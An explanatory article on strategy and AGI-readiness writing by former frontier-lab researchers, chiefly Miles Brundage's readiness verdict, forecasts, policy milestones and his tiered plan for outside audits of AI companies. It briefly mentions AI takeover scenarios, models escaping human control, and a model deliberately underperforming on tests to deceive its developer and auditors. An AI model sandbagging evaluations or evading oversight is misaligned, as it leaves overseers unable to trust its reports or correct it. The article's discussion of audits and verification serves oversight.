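# Strategy and AGI readiness writing by former frontier lab researchers

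## Who the writers are and what leaving allowed them to say

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In recent years, researchers have steadily left these companies and then published forecasts, strategy essays and, in a few cases, their own tests of AI systems. Many had worked on safety or policy. They write about when very powerful AI will arrive, who will control it, and what companies and governments should do before then.

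Most of this writing is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. The definition is loose, and some of the writers dislike the term. In his October 2024 farewell post, *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, Miles Brundage called AGI an "overloaded phrase" because it suggests a single threshold, whereas he sees a series of levels. A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it ("superintelligence"), and people disagree about whether it will be slow or fast.

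Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. OODA Loop's *Another OpenAI researcher quits* describes it as keeping AI working toward human goals and not against them. Capabilities research makes AI systems able to do more, as opposed to making them safer. Alignment and capabilities research overlap, since a model that follows instructions well is also a better product. The outcome these writers fear most from a severe alignment failure is AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control of the world against humanity's wishes.

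Two works by former OpenAI staff became famous, and readers tend to judge the rest against them. Leopold Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI much smarter than people. In June 2024 he published "Situational Awareness", a book-length series of essays. He extrapolated growth in computing power and algorithmic efficiency, concluded that AGI by 2027 was plausible and superintelligence likely soon after, and urged the United States to treat the matter as a national security project and stay ahead of China. "AI 2027", by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean, followed in April 2025. It is a month-by-month scenario in which AI systems take over the work of AI research during 2027. The story then splits into two endings, one of which is an AI takeover.

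### The writers

| Writer | Former employer and role | Left | Main themes | Since leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miles Brundage | OpenAI: head of policy research, then senior adviser for AGI readiness | October 2024 | Readiness, regulation, outside audits | Founded the nonprofit AVERI (launched January 2026) |
| Paul Christiano | OpenAI: led alignment research | 2021 | Odds of catastrophe, takeoff, responsible scaling | Founded the Alignment Research Center; later head of safety at the US government's AI standards centre; on the OpenAI Foundation board since September 2026 |
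| Richard Ngo | DeepMind: research engineer. OpenAI: governance researcher and in-house futurist | DeepMind 2020, OpenAI 2024 | Concentrated power, the history of AI safety | Independent |
| Steven Adler | OpenAI: safety researcher and programme manager | November 2024 | Tests of ChatGPT, the race to AGI | Independent; writes a newsletter |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI: governance researcher | April 2024 | Timelines, scenarios | Founded the AI Futures Project |
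| Ilya Sutskever | OpenAI: cofounder and chief scientist | May 2024 | Limits of scaling up present methods | Founded Safe Superintelligence (2024) |
| Andrej Karpathy | OpenAI: founding member, researcher | February 2024 | Why capable AI agents may take longer | Founded Eureka Labs, an education company (2024) |
| Yann LeCun | Meta: chief AI scientist | Late 2025 | Doubts about language models as a path to AGI | Founded AMI Labs |

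"Former" means different things in different rows. Brundage has stayed outside the labs, and Fortune (2026) reported the launch of his institute, AVERI (the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute), which pushes for external audits of frontier models. Christiano has partly returned to OpenAI. *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) announced his seat on the board that oversees the company, and Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, still described him as a sitting member in November. He wrote his 2018 and 2019 essays as an OpenAI employee and those after 2021 from outside the company, and anything he writes now, he writes as a member of its board.

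Adler announced his exit from OpenAI in late January 2025, but he had stopped working there in mid-November 2024, according to BGR's *ChatGPT Safety Researcher Quits, Says He's 'Pretty Terrified'*. His knowledge of the company's internal affairs is therefore a little older than it would be if he had left in January.

### Review before publication, and silence after leaving

OpenAI reviews its staff's research before publication. Brundage, who helped write several versions of the company's policy, still thinks some limits of this kind are reasonable, but he wrote that "for me the constraints have become too much." OpenAI had become so prominent, and its output drew scrutiny from so many angles, that he found it hard to publish on all the topics he cared about.

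Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, summarised Brundage's post as saying that OpenAI had placed increasingly restrictive limits on his published research. Brundage's own wording is a little milder, and in explaining his decision he gives no example of a paper that the company blocked. Meyer does recall that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had berated Helen Toner, then a board member, over a safety paper she had coauthored that implicitly criticised OpenAI. Such treatment of a director gave ordinary employees reason to be careful.

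Brundage also left so that people would be more likely to believe him. When people in industry say that AI is advancing fast and that policymakers must hurry, listeners often dismiss it as hype. He also thought that working closely with colleagues every day had probably biased him, despite his efforts to be impartial. He would lose access to some information about the newest systems, but he judged that enough was public to justify urgency. OpenAI offered him funding, computing credits and early access to models for his next project, and he had not decided whether to accept, since doing so might compromise his independence or the appearance of it.

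Until May 2024, leaving OpenAI did not by itself free anyone to speak. That month, the journalist Kelsey Piper described in Vox the agreement OpenAI asked departing staff to sign. Willison (2024) reproduced the central passage. The agreement barred former employees from criticising the company for the rest of their lives and from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who declined to sign or broke its terms could lose all the equity they had already earned, which for many was probably worth millions of dollars.

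The pressure depended on when employees saw the paperwork. When they joined OpenAI, they accepted a contract that required them to sign a "general release" when they left or forfeit their vested equity. A general release normally waives the right to sue over past events. They learned only when they left that OpenAI's version also banned them from criticizing the company for life, and by then they would lose the equity if they refused to sign.

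Kokotajlo refused to sign the agreement and accepted the loss of equity that made up about 85% of his family's net worth. He said he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time of AGI. William Saunders, who had worked on the superalignment team, resigned in February 2024 and said "no comment" when people asked why. Because the agreement barred signers from disclosing that it existed, outsiders could not tell whether an answer like that, or much of the silence around OpenAI departures before that spring, reflected a contract or ordinary discretion.

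After Piper's report, OpenAI dropped the terms and emailed former employees to release them. Altman wrote that he had not known about the threat to equity, although his signature appeared on documents that gave the company broad power over it. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 forum post, argued that the emails had probably not gone to everyone, since few former employees had publicly confirmed their release. Because of the secrecy clause, only an explicit statement could show that a given person was free to talk. The post invited former staff to make such statements, and a spreadsheet recorded their answers.

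In June 2024 thirteen current and former lab employees, eleven of them from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Their complaint went beyond one company's exit papers. Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, and many of the dangers that worried the signatories broke no law, because no law yet dealt with them. They asked AI companies for four commitments:

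- to stop making or enforcing agreements that forbid criticism over risk;
- to create an anonymous channel to the board, to regulators and to a qualified independent body;
- to support open criticism, so long as trade secrets stay protected;
- to refrain from punishing people who disclose risk-related confidential information publicly after other channels have failed.

Six of the thirteen withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

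### Ngo's account of his own silence

Richard Ngo, who worked at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024, says fear restrained him even apart from any contract. In September 2026, reacting to Christiano's new position, he wrote that many of his actions at the company were "governed by fear of getting on the wrong side of OpenAI execs". He often made excuses for conduct that contradicted OpenAI's stated goal of making AGI go well for humanity. He says he was far from alone. When the board tried to dismiss Altman in November 2023, several senior safety researchers feared losing their influence and pushed hard to bring him back. Many people also kept quiet about misbehaviour because of the non-disparagement agreements.

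Ngo's *What just happened?* (2026), an essay from the previous month, gives two examples. While writing it, he reopened an old forum post in which Adam Shimi questioned the AI safety community's reluctance to criticise AI companies. He found that he had voted strongly against it, which he thinks he did because he was scared of alienating OpenAI. He also remembers Altman arguing, in 2022 or 2023, that faster progress on algorithms would make AI safer by using up spare computing power before it could feed a sudden jump in capabilities. Ngo now says he was "flinching away" from the possibility that Altman's stated reasons were not his real ones. He stopped trusting those reasons only later, when he heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums to build new chip factories, which would increase the supply of computing power that the argument treated as a danger.

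Ngo is speaking from memory, and he gave the September part of his account during a quarrel, as a reason for others not to join OpenAI, so it is fair to discount it somewhat. But the vote on Shimi's post dates from the time and reflects badly on Ngo himself, which makes it harder to dismiss as point-scoring. His account also has to fit with his interview with the physicist Steve Hsu, in which he recalled having a lot of intellectual freedom at OpenAI. He said that Altman had recruited him personally and met him regularly, and that he felt little of the usual pressure to do particular kinds of research.

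The two recollections are compatible, since a researcher can be free to think about almost anything and still not feel free to think badly of the person who hired him. Brundage and Ngo, who overlapped at OpenAI for about three years, describe different problems. Brundage knew what he wanted to publish and found the process too restrictive, while Ngo says he avoided forming the criticism in the first place. A better review policy would have helped Brundage but probably not Ngo.

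### Who leaves, and who writes

People who leave a lab and then write about it are unrepresentative of those who worked there. Brundage left partly to publish more, and a survey of departed writers will over-represent people with that motive. The four writers with the most to say about strategy all spent time at OpenAI and all worked on safety, alignment or governance. Meyer reports that by August 2024 around half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left within a few months. People who build new capabilities are a large part of any frontier lab but hardly appear among these four. Other researchers go straight to a competitor, as John Schulman and Jan Leike did when they moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2024, and presumably come under the new employer's rules.

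Those who stay may know something the leavers do not, or may weigh the same facts differently. Ngo's explanation is harsher. He holds that most people doing "alignment" work at OpenAI and Anthropic are significantly deceiving themselves about its effects. He may be right, but people who quit have an interest in believing this, and people who stayed have an interest in rejecting it. The leavers also disagree among themselves. Brundage wrote in his farewell post that, for most people, working at OpenAI was one of the most impactful things they could do.

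People who stay at the labs sometimes speak out too. The blog Windows on Theory (2026) carries essays on AI safety and mass surveillance, and the surveillance essay includes a note that the opinions are the author's own and do not represent OpenAI. Newton (2026), in *The AI warnings are coming from inside the lab*, called frontier labs "lousy messengers" on safety but thought it foolish to ignore them. Christiano's statement cites a post by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that resonated with him on the dangers of AI systems rapidly improving themselves. By late 2026, general alarm about AI no longer distinguished people who had left the labs from those who had stayed.

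Criticizing an employer bluntly is still easier after resigning. In October 2026, a safety employee who had recently quit OpenAI published an essay arguing that the company's fast-paced culture raised the risk of failures, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). Under the exit terms in place before May 2024, the employee could have lost all their vested equity for publishing such an essay.

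We can learn very little about opinion inside the labs by counting the departed researchers who expect a catastrophe. A departed researcher's report of a particular contract, meeting or product launch deserves more weight, because other people can check it against documents and the memories of people who were there. Piper checked reports about the exit agreement this way, and OpenAI withdrew the agreement.

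## Miles Brundage on whether anyone is ready for AGI

Brundage's last job at OpenAI was to advise its executives and board on AGI readiness. He had joined more than six years earlier as a research scientist on the policy team, after a doctorate at Arizona State University, a postdoctoral post at Oxford and some time at the US Department of Energy. He later ran policy research. His teams started OpenAI's external red teaming, in which outsiders try to make a model misbehave, and drove the work on its first system cards, the reports on risks and testing that accompany a new model. When he wrote in October 2024 that nobody was ready for AGI, he was partly assessing his own work.

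By then Brundage had begun to distinguish between OpenAI's readiness to handle increasingly powerful AI and the world's readiness to manage it, including by regulating OpenAI. He had already told the executives and the board what he thought the company's gaps were, and he expected to do more about the world's gaps from outside OpenAI. His farewell post does not list what he told the board, so it is limited evidence about OpenAI.

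The AGI Readiness team disbanded when Brundage left OpenAI. Its economic researchers, led by Pamela Mishkin, moved under the company's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, and the other members joined various teams. Brundage worked on handing some projects to Josh Achiam, who was building a group called Mission Alignment. *End of an Era*, an article about the exit in the newsletter Obsolete, reported a suspicion that executives had stopped listening to Brundage, but acknowledged that he might have few complaints. In his parting message to colleagues, Brundage said people almost always overestimate the downsides of raising concerns, though Ngo remembers being afraid to raise them.

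### What "ready" means

Brundage used "ready for AGI" to mean, roughly, being able "to safely, securely, and beneficially develop, deploy, and govern increasingly capable AI systems." OpenAI defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, so by that definition there is, at least in principle, a point at which AGI has arrived. Brundage thinks in terms of levels of capability, and a lab that can cope with one level may be unprepared for the next.

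By this standard, he wrote, neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready, and neither was the world. He didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. He said it left open whether the company and the world were on track to be ready in time, which would depend on safety culture, how regulation changed companies' incentives, and how hard safety turned out to be. He considered recent additions to OpenAI's board steps in the right direction, but thought the remaining gaps were large enough to keep him working in AI policy for the rest of his career.

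With those qualifications, the claim is milder than it first sounds. Being unready for AGI today is worrying only if AGI is likely to arrive before the world is ready, and Brundage did not say whether it would.

Lab leaders have since said much the same about the world's readiness. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in 2026 of a "slow and rickety policy apparatus" that now has to deal with fast-growing risks. TechTarget's *The AI safety crunch and how enterprises should deal with it* (2026) reported OpenAI's call for mandatory national legislation, and Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, described a statement in which about 1,337 employees asked the United States to help them pace AI progress. But it is easier for an executive to admit that governments are behind than that their own company is unready, and we have only Brundage's word that OpenAI's leaders privately agreed theirs was.

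### Why he changed his mind about forecasting

For years Brundage thought people put too much effort into predicting when AI would reach a given level. In an early interview, 80,000 Hours' *Miles Brundage on the world’s desperate need for AI strategists*, he discussed AI-assisted hacking, automated fake news and autonomous drones. He said that preparing for them requires knowing what near-term trends make possible, but not necessarily a detailed forecast of dates.

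He still held a version of this view in May 2023. Brundage (2023) argued in *Scoring Humanity's Progress on AI Governance* that the structural problems of AI policy look similar at most points in time. For example, a few leading labs hold most of the computing power, and their capabilities steadily spread to smaller labs. He called many strategic ideas "atemporal", meaning that people should act on them whatever the current state of AI. He granted that some trends might be irreversible, so time was limited.

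In the farewell post he announced that he had changed his mind. He did not retract the idea that many good policies are the same whether AGI is three years off or ten, but he had concluded that most policymakers won't act unless they think a matter is urgent, so someone has to explain credibly why it is, if it is. His example was the long series of warnings governments received about pandemic preparedness before COVID. He wanted the case for urgency to rest on quantitative tests of AI systems, extrapolations from those tests, and analysis of what particular policies would achieve.

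This new use of forecasts is slightly awkward. Like a planner who uses a forecast privately, an advocate who uses one to get politicians to act wants it to be accurate, but the advocate also has a reason to make it sound certain. Brundage saw a different difficulty, that policy might stay slow even if forecasting became very rigorous.

### "Time's Up for AI Policy"

On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering. The same day, Brundage predicted in *Time's Up for AI Policy* that AI that "exceeds human performance in nearly every cognitive domain" was "almost certain to be built and deployed in the next few years." He left the word "cognitive" out of the subtitle, and this would extend the forecast to physical work, but he argued only for the forecast about cognitive work.

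Brundage first explained how language models had come so far. Companies trained very large neural networks to predict text from the internet, then gave them feedback on how well they solved real tasks. With enough trial and error, he argued, AI can outperform people at any well-defined task, and o3 showed that superhuman coding and mathematics were coming sooner than many had expected. He thought the next gains needed no new paradigm. Companies would do far more of this trial-and-error training (reinforcement learning), combine it with agents that operate a computer, build bigger data centres and hand more AI research to AI. He thought ideas, chips and energy would not run out unless there was a war over AI or a disaster that led governments to crack down.

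The weak point in Brundage's argument is the step from well-defined tasks to nearly every cognitive domain, because much skilled work is not well defined. He admitted that some problems are easier than others to set up for reinforcement learning, but held that "nothing doable on a computer is safe". Progress in coding and mathematics has since supported his view, but whether the same will happen with messier work is still disputed. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026), recorded in July, treated the gap between clean and messy tasks as one of the four biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting.

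The essay is also thinner than the kind of argument he had called for in October. He offered videos and reading lists instead of an extrapolation, and conceded that he had no airtight case. He said that people at the labs had no secret insight and that the evidence was all public. Yet he answered the suspicion that company chiefs were hyping their products with "please, please trust me — it's not." He had left OpenAI partly because people discount such assurances from insiders.

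His advice to readers was to help with AI governance immediately, or within a few months, and to stop planning careers that would pay off years later. He had recently decided that security should come first, since a government cannot control a technology whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can steal. He therefore wanted a large public-private partnership to build secure chips and data centres. He also asked Congress to fund the US AI Safety Institute, which tested models for the government, and the Bureau of Industry and Security, which oversees chip exports. He saw no time for "10,000 more papers and 100 more blue-ribbon commissions." He set the end of 2025 as the deadline for, among other things:

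- comprehensive AI regulation in the United States;
- many more AI engineers and scientists in government, with security clearances;
- much better safety culture and processes at the companies;
- significant progress in international talks on military AI.

### What became of the milestones

Brundage named four events that would shape how future AI was governed: the first actions of the Trump administration, the first actions of the new Congress, a British AI bill, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

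The administration began by repealing President Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, as Zvi recorded in *AI #100*, a weekly newsletter. The next month, Vice President JD Vance said at the Paris summit that followed Britain's AI Safety Summit, "I'm not here to talk about AI safety." Whittlestone quoted him in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested* to show how far official interest in AI safety had fallen. Brundage, who was in Paris, published his reaction from the airport the day Vance spoke.

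The federal government's approach to AI had changed by mid-2026. The White House issued an executive order on AI innovation and security at the start of June, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). ARI, an advocacy group with its own blueprint for federal AI law, wrote that the administration was regularly blocking frontier model releases based on criteria it had not specified. Blocking releases is a stronger intervention than anything Brundage requested in 2024, but this is hardly the regulation he had in mind, since companies cannot prepare to meet criteria they have not been shown.

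Congress did not pass a comprehensive law by his deadline. In June 2026 Representatives Obernolte and Trahan had a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, and OpenAI published a rival framework that would write several state laws into federal law and bar states from making their own. Strict liability, under which developers would pay for harm even if they had not been careless, was still a proposal in October, when Kahn (2026) described it in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*. Meanwhile, California, New York and Illinois had each passed a frontier AI safety law.

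After earlier delays, the British government postponed its bill in mid-2025 by at least another year. The European code came out in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused. In comments on a draft that January, Brundage had judged that big companies could mostly comply with even the most demanding requirements. Of his four milestones, the code came closest to what he wanted, although he later worried that American political pressure would weaken enforcement of the EU AI Act, the law behind it.

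The administration kept the US AI Safety Institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. OpenAI's 2026 framework would strengthen the center.

### The gaps he lists

Brundage had called for comprehensive American regulation by the end of 2025. In early 2026, he wrote in *We're in Triage Mode for AI Policy* that "we are running well behind on that goal". He did not revisit the other three items on the list, but he described what was missing more precisely than before.

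He pointed out that California's law requires a frontier developer to publish a safety policy, but the policy can be "garbage". From 2027, New York's law will also require the policy to be detailed, but it can still be bad. Nobody outside the company had to check whether staff followed the policy, and no company had to disclose in detail how it wants its models to behave or how well they comply.

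Brundage's complaints about companies go back to May 2025, when he argued in *Why We Need to Think Bigger in AI Policy (Literally)* that regulators and testers focus too much on single AI systems and too little on the organisations that run them. The usual argument for a model's safety had been that it was too weak to do much harm. As that stops being true, safety depends more on whether thieves can get at the model, and therefore on routine matters such as how fast a company patches its software or whether staff open work accounts on personal phones. It also depends on who is using the model. A burst of requests about flaws in an open-source program may come from the volunteers who maintain it or from a government agency planning an attack, and only a company that investigates its customers can tell which.

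A company may also never sell its best model and instead use it privately to build the next one. Outsiders who start testing only when a product launch approaches will miss that model. A company with enough to gain may also cheat, as Volkswagen did when it programmed cars to pass emissions tests but pollute on the road. More thorough testing doesn't solve this, because testers also need to know whether the company has given them the real model.

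The shortfalls he sees in governments and society are more scattered. Public health budgets shrank in 2025, when he thought the risk of AI-assisted pandemics called for advance orders of vaccines and cheaper far-UVC lamps, whose ultraviolet light kills airborne germs. Work on patching open-source code before AI-assisted hackers exploit it had barely started. Safety research had little money compared with capabilities research, and companies often withheld the information it needed. He thought most of the public neither knew nor cared about most of this. In February 2025, his *Some Very Important Things (That I Won't Be Working On This Year)* had listed helping people "feel the AGI" first among five important topics he was leaving to others. He uses the phrase to mean keeping in mind how remarkable present AI is, how much further it can go, and what one owes the world as a result.

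He recommends triage. He thinks society can at best remove 80% of the risk with 20% of the effort it would have made if AI had moved more slowly and governments had started sooner. That might be just enough to avoid an engineered plague that kills billions, an AI takeover or a permanent worldwide dictatorship. He expects some lesser disasters anyway. Qualified auditors are scarce, so he would have them examine a few dozen companies at most. He is concentrating on the seventh most capable developer, though he also worries about the 70th.

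### Whether anyone could measure readiness

Brundage came closest to measuring readiness in the 2023 essay, where he gave humanity letter grades for six ingredients of good AI governance. He assumed that AGI or superintelligence would arrive within the decade and graded where current trends were leading. The last column lists a related shortfall from the triage essay for each grade.

| Ingredient | Grade, May 2023 | Shortfall, early 2026 |
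|---|---|---|
| Shared understanding of the stakes | B- | Most people know little about the subject |
| Technical tools for safety and policy | C- | Research lacks money and access to company information |
| Regulation | C+ | The laws of 2025 all have "fatal flaws" |
| Public say in decisions about AI | D+ | Few outside checks on the people who control the strongest systems |
| Resilience of society | F | Cuts to public health, few new defences against pandemics |
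| Steering technology towards defence | D+ | A late start on protecting software and infrastructure |

These grades are Brundage's own judgement, and he worked for OpenAI when he gave them. In explaining the D+ for public input, he praised OpenAI's investment in it. He also wrote that he would probably never give an A in any category, because he wanted people to keep looking for what they had missed. That is a sensible attitude for a safety team, but it has an obvious flaw as a way to measure readiness, since no one can ever be graded as ready.

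The most serious objection to Brundage's October 2024 verdict is that the definition of readiness is so broad that anyone could find something undone in any year and conclude that the world is not ready. The definition covers safety, security and benefit, in development, deployment and government, for systems that keep improving.

Brundage's *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence*, published in June 2025, is in effect a reply. Other industries have settled what counts as safe enough. Regulators limit contaminants in food and specify the tests an aeroplane must pass, without demanding perfection. Brundage argued that frontier AI needs the same kind of agreed standard, incentives to meet it, and evidence that companies do meet it. He prefers federal fines as the incentive, but lists insurance premiums and procurement rules among the alternatives. A lab would then be ready for a given level of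 AI if it met the standard for that level and could prove it. This answers the objection in principle. It also means that until such a standard exists, "not ready" is closer to an expert's opinion than to a finding.

Parts of readiness are easier to check. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) set out 15 regulatory goals that would help governments find and study AI risks, and concluded that Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, the UK and the US all had substantial room to do more. One can count how many of these goals a country has met. The labs are harder to assess, and an outsider would struggle to show that one was ready. Brundage and many coauthors (2026) wrote in a paper on auditing that outsiders have no reliable way to judge whether leading developers' safety claims are accurate. In September, Osborne and Barez (2026) were still calling for better tools to measure safety,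 in *Flying blind into the AI age*.

The forecast is easier to test, because Brundage bet on it. Ten days after "Time's Up", *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* set out ten tasks and the terms of his bet with Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models. If AI can do at least eight of the tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. At those odds the bet makes sense only for someone at least 91% sure of winning (20,000 divided by 22,000), which roughly matches "almost certain". The money is weaker evidence of Brundage's confidence than it looks, because each man has promised to donate his stake whoever wins, and the result decides only who picks the charity.

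Four of the tasks are things an ordinary adult might manage, such as following the plot of a new film. Two need an expert: writing legal briefs without invented cases, and producing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code. The last four are to write Pulitzer-calibre books, write Oscar-calibre screenplays, make Nobel-calibre discoveries, and translate published mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. Brundage still wins if AI fails two tasks, so he needs it to manage at least two of these four even if it manages everything else. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 54 people put his chance of winning at 17%. That figure should not count for much now, because AI improved greatly at research mathematics and machine-checked proof during 2026. He could also lose the bet and still be right about "the next few years", because that phrase has no end date.

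If Brundage was too confident, the policies he wanted in a hurry would suffer for it. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) proposes that governments avoid heavy regulation for now and build the capacity to regulate well if the need becomes clear. Brundage wants that capacity too, but he does not think there is time to wait for clarity. In early 2026 he wrote that people in AI companies and in government kept telling each other that Congress was broken and that nothing happens in an election year. He agreed that Congress was broken, but thought that saying so was helping to waste another year.

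## Miles Brundage's plan for outside audits of AI companies

Brundage thinks outside auditors could supply much of the evidence that American AI laws do not yet demand. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes how this would work. The paper has 48 authors, including Steven Adler and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and notes that signing it did not mean endorsing every claim. Several authors work for organisations that test AI systems and two for a company that insures against AI risks, so some likely auditors and insurers helped write the plan for their own industry.

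### What an audit would examine

Under the paper's definition, a frontier AI audit requires an outside body to verify a developer's safety and security claims and to evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks require deep, secure access to information the company does not publish, so even sophisticated testing of a public chatbot is not an audit. Without the evaluation, a company could pass by claiming only that it thought about safety before a release, and confirming that would tell the public very little.

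The plan applies to general-purpose AI no more than a year behind the state of the art, and mainly to companies that keep their model weights private. Auditors would cover four kinds of risk:

- deliberate misuse, for instance in cyberattacks or the making of biological weapons;
- unintended behaviour, from deleting important files to escaping human control;
- theft of, or tampering with, model weights, research or customer data;
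- social harms that arise as people use AI, such as emotional dependence or encouragement of self-harm.

The list leaves out slower changes, such as people losing skills by relying on AI, because these are hard to link to one company's actions. The authors compared the list with the 300 latest entries in a public database of AI incidents. It covered all of them except those that did not involve frontier AI or did no very serious harm. The second exception makes the test fairly easy to pass. Even so, the list is broader than the California and New York laws, which do not cover the social harms.

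Brundage had already argued in 2025 that testers focus too much on single models. The paper explains how even a perfectly accurate test can mislead. An auditor may examine the flagship product and never see a riskier version built for one customer. The company may change its filters or connect new tools after the audit. Components that are safe separately may be dangerous together, as when a user splits a harmful job into innocent-looking requests. A company may also secure its public service but leave its training computers poorly protected, so that a thief who steals the weights can run the model without any of the filters.

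Brundage and his co-authors want auditors to study a company's models, its computing hardware and its governance together. If a company cannot account for some of its computing power, it may have a model that the auditors have not seen. Knowing who wrote a safety document, and under what pressure, helps an auditor decide how far to trust it.

### Four levels of assurance

Each audit would include an AI Assurance Level (AAL), which indicates how much confidence its conclusions deserve. Brundage and his coauthors acknowledge that the cost estimates below are very uncertain.

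| Level | Length | Access to systems | Access to the organisation | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, with some filters on or off | Selected documents, written assurances, key staff | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | A partial view of the model's internals, sample logs, records of computing use | Safety documents, records of decisions and incidents, interviews across teams | $1 million or more |
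| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, weights and training data, with continuous monitoring | Authority to examine any system, process or decision | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs and hardware checks in addition | Several independent teams, inspections at short notice | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1 the auditor largely relies on what the company says. Standard tests can reveal some dangerous abilities, and reading the documents can reveal glaring contradictions. The auditor cannot detect abilities that only skilled prompting brings out, staff who ignore the written policy, or anything the company hides. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. Some other professions would not call this an audit. Brundage and his coauthors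 place METR's earlier review of an Anthropic risk report among the first examples.

An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on direct evidence. The auditor repeats some of the company's tests, reads the records of release decisions and asks staff how they actually made those decisions. Statistical signatures help confirm that the audited model is the one customers use. These checks should expose sloppiness, selective reporting and broken rules in the areas the auditor samples. But the auditor still assumes that those areas are representative and that the company is not actively lying.

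At AAL-3 the auditors can look at anything and follow major decisions as the company makes them. They should catch most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs. They still have to assume that their monitoring equipment works and that at least one auditor is honest and competent. Someone convinced that the company would cheat at every opportunity should not rely on an AAL-3 audit when the stakes are very high.

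AAL-4 is designed for that sceptic. A lab might show auditors a well-behaved model and run another one elsewhere, much as Volkswagen rigged its emissions tests. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discussed this as the "Volkswagen problem" in an interview, *Why AI Needs Independent Auditors, with Miles Brundage*. AAL-4 auditors therefore also look for whatever the company has left out.

Auditors would check whether the company's computing hardware is doing what the company says it is. Chips would produce signed records of their configuration, and auditors would take some chips apart to check for tampering. Inspectors would visit without warning. Employees could earn a bounty for reporting undeclared computing power. Several audit teams would work independently, and specialists would try to defeat the verification system. Some of these measures would also help if a model deliberately performed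 badly in tests, possibly deceiving the company as well as the auditors.

Even an AAL-4 audit could miss an entirely new evasion technique or an unknown flaw in the cryptography. Brundage and his coauthors think AAL-4 audits might one day be strong enough to check compliance with a safety agreement between the United States and China.

In January 2026 they thought AAL-2 would be feasible by the middle of the year and that, with heavy investment, AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the leading companies. The date for AAL-4 looks optimistic, because researchers had tried one of its building blocks, tests that keep both sides' secrets, only on small models that no company was selling.

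### An example: "our model weights are secure"

Suppose a lab claims that its model weights are secure. Nobody can verify this, because the claim does not specify which weights or which attackers it covers. Brundage and his coauthors attribute part of the shortage of verification so far to vague company claims. The lab could make its claim verifiable by specifying that no outsider, including a well-funded criminal gang, can copy the weights of its best model. Brundage and his coauthors do not work through this example, but most of it follows from their definitions.

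At AAL-1, the auditor reads the security policy, collects signed statements from managers and interviews a few key people. Querying the model reveals almost nothing about where its weights are stored. If the policy puts nobody in charge of access to the weights, the auditor should notice. If the auditor finds no problems, they can conclude only that the company describes sensible protections and that its documents do not contradict the description.

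At AAL-2, a security specialist checks whether the protections exist, reads reports of past incidents and tries to break in. If the attempt fails, the auditor can conclude that the sampled controls were in place, that staff followed them, and that a skilled team could not reach the weights in the time it had. A stronger attacker might still succeed. The auditor may also have missed a copy of the weights in a customer's data centre, and cannot rule out an employee leaving with them on a USB stick.

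At AAL-4, the auditors account for every machine that could hold a copy of the model's weights, and tamper-evident logs record each transfer. The auditors can conclude that no copy has left those machines since monitoring began, even if the company has tried to mislead them. They cannot rule out that someone stole the weights earlier and still has them.

### AVERI, and who would demand audits

Brundage cofounded AVERI in 2025, and he wrote in *The Launch of AVERI* that its purpose is to make outside auditing of frontier AI "effective and universal". The think tank does not intend to become a large audit firm. It plans to write more detailed standards, build tools for auditors, run pilot audits with companies and propose policies.

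Fortune reported that AVERI had raised $7.5 million at its launch, out of the $13 million it sought to fund 14 staff and two years of work. No single donor provides a majority of its funding. According to TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026), it accepts no cash from frontier developers but takes API credits for using their models. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab have offered such credits.

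AVERI also takes donations from current and former employees of frontier companies, as long as they are not executives. Brundage presents these donors as people who know the companies from the inside and want more accountability. That may well be true, but some of them presumably own shares in those companies. METR refuses donations from AI companies' staff. FAR.AI, another organisation that tests AI systems, sells services to developers but limits that income to 10% of its revenue, according to its *We are committed to transparency*.

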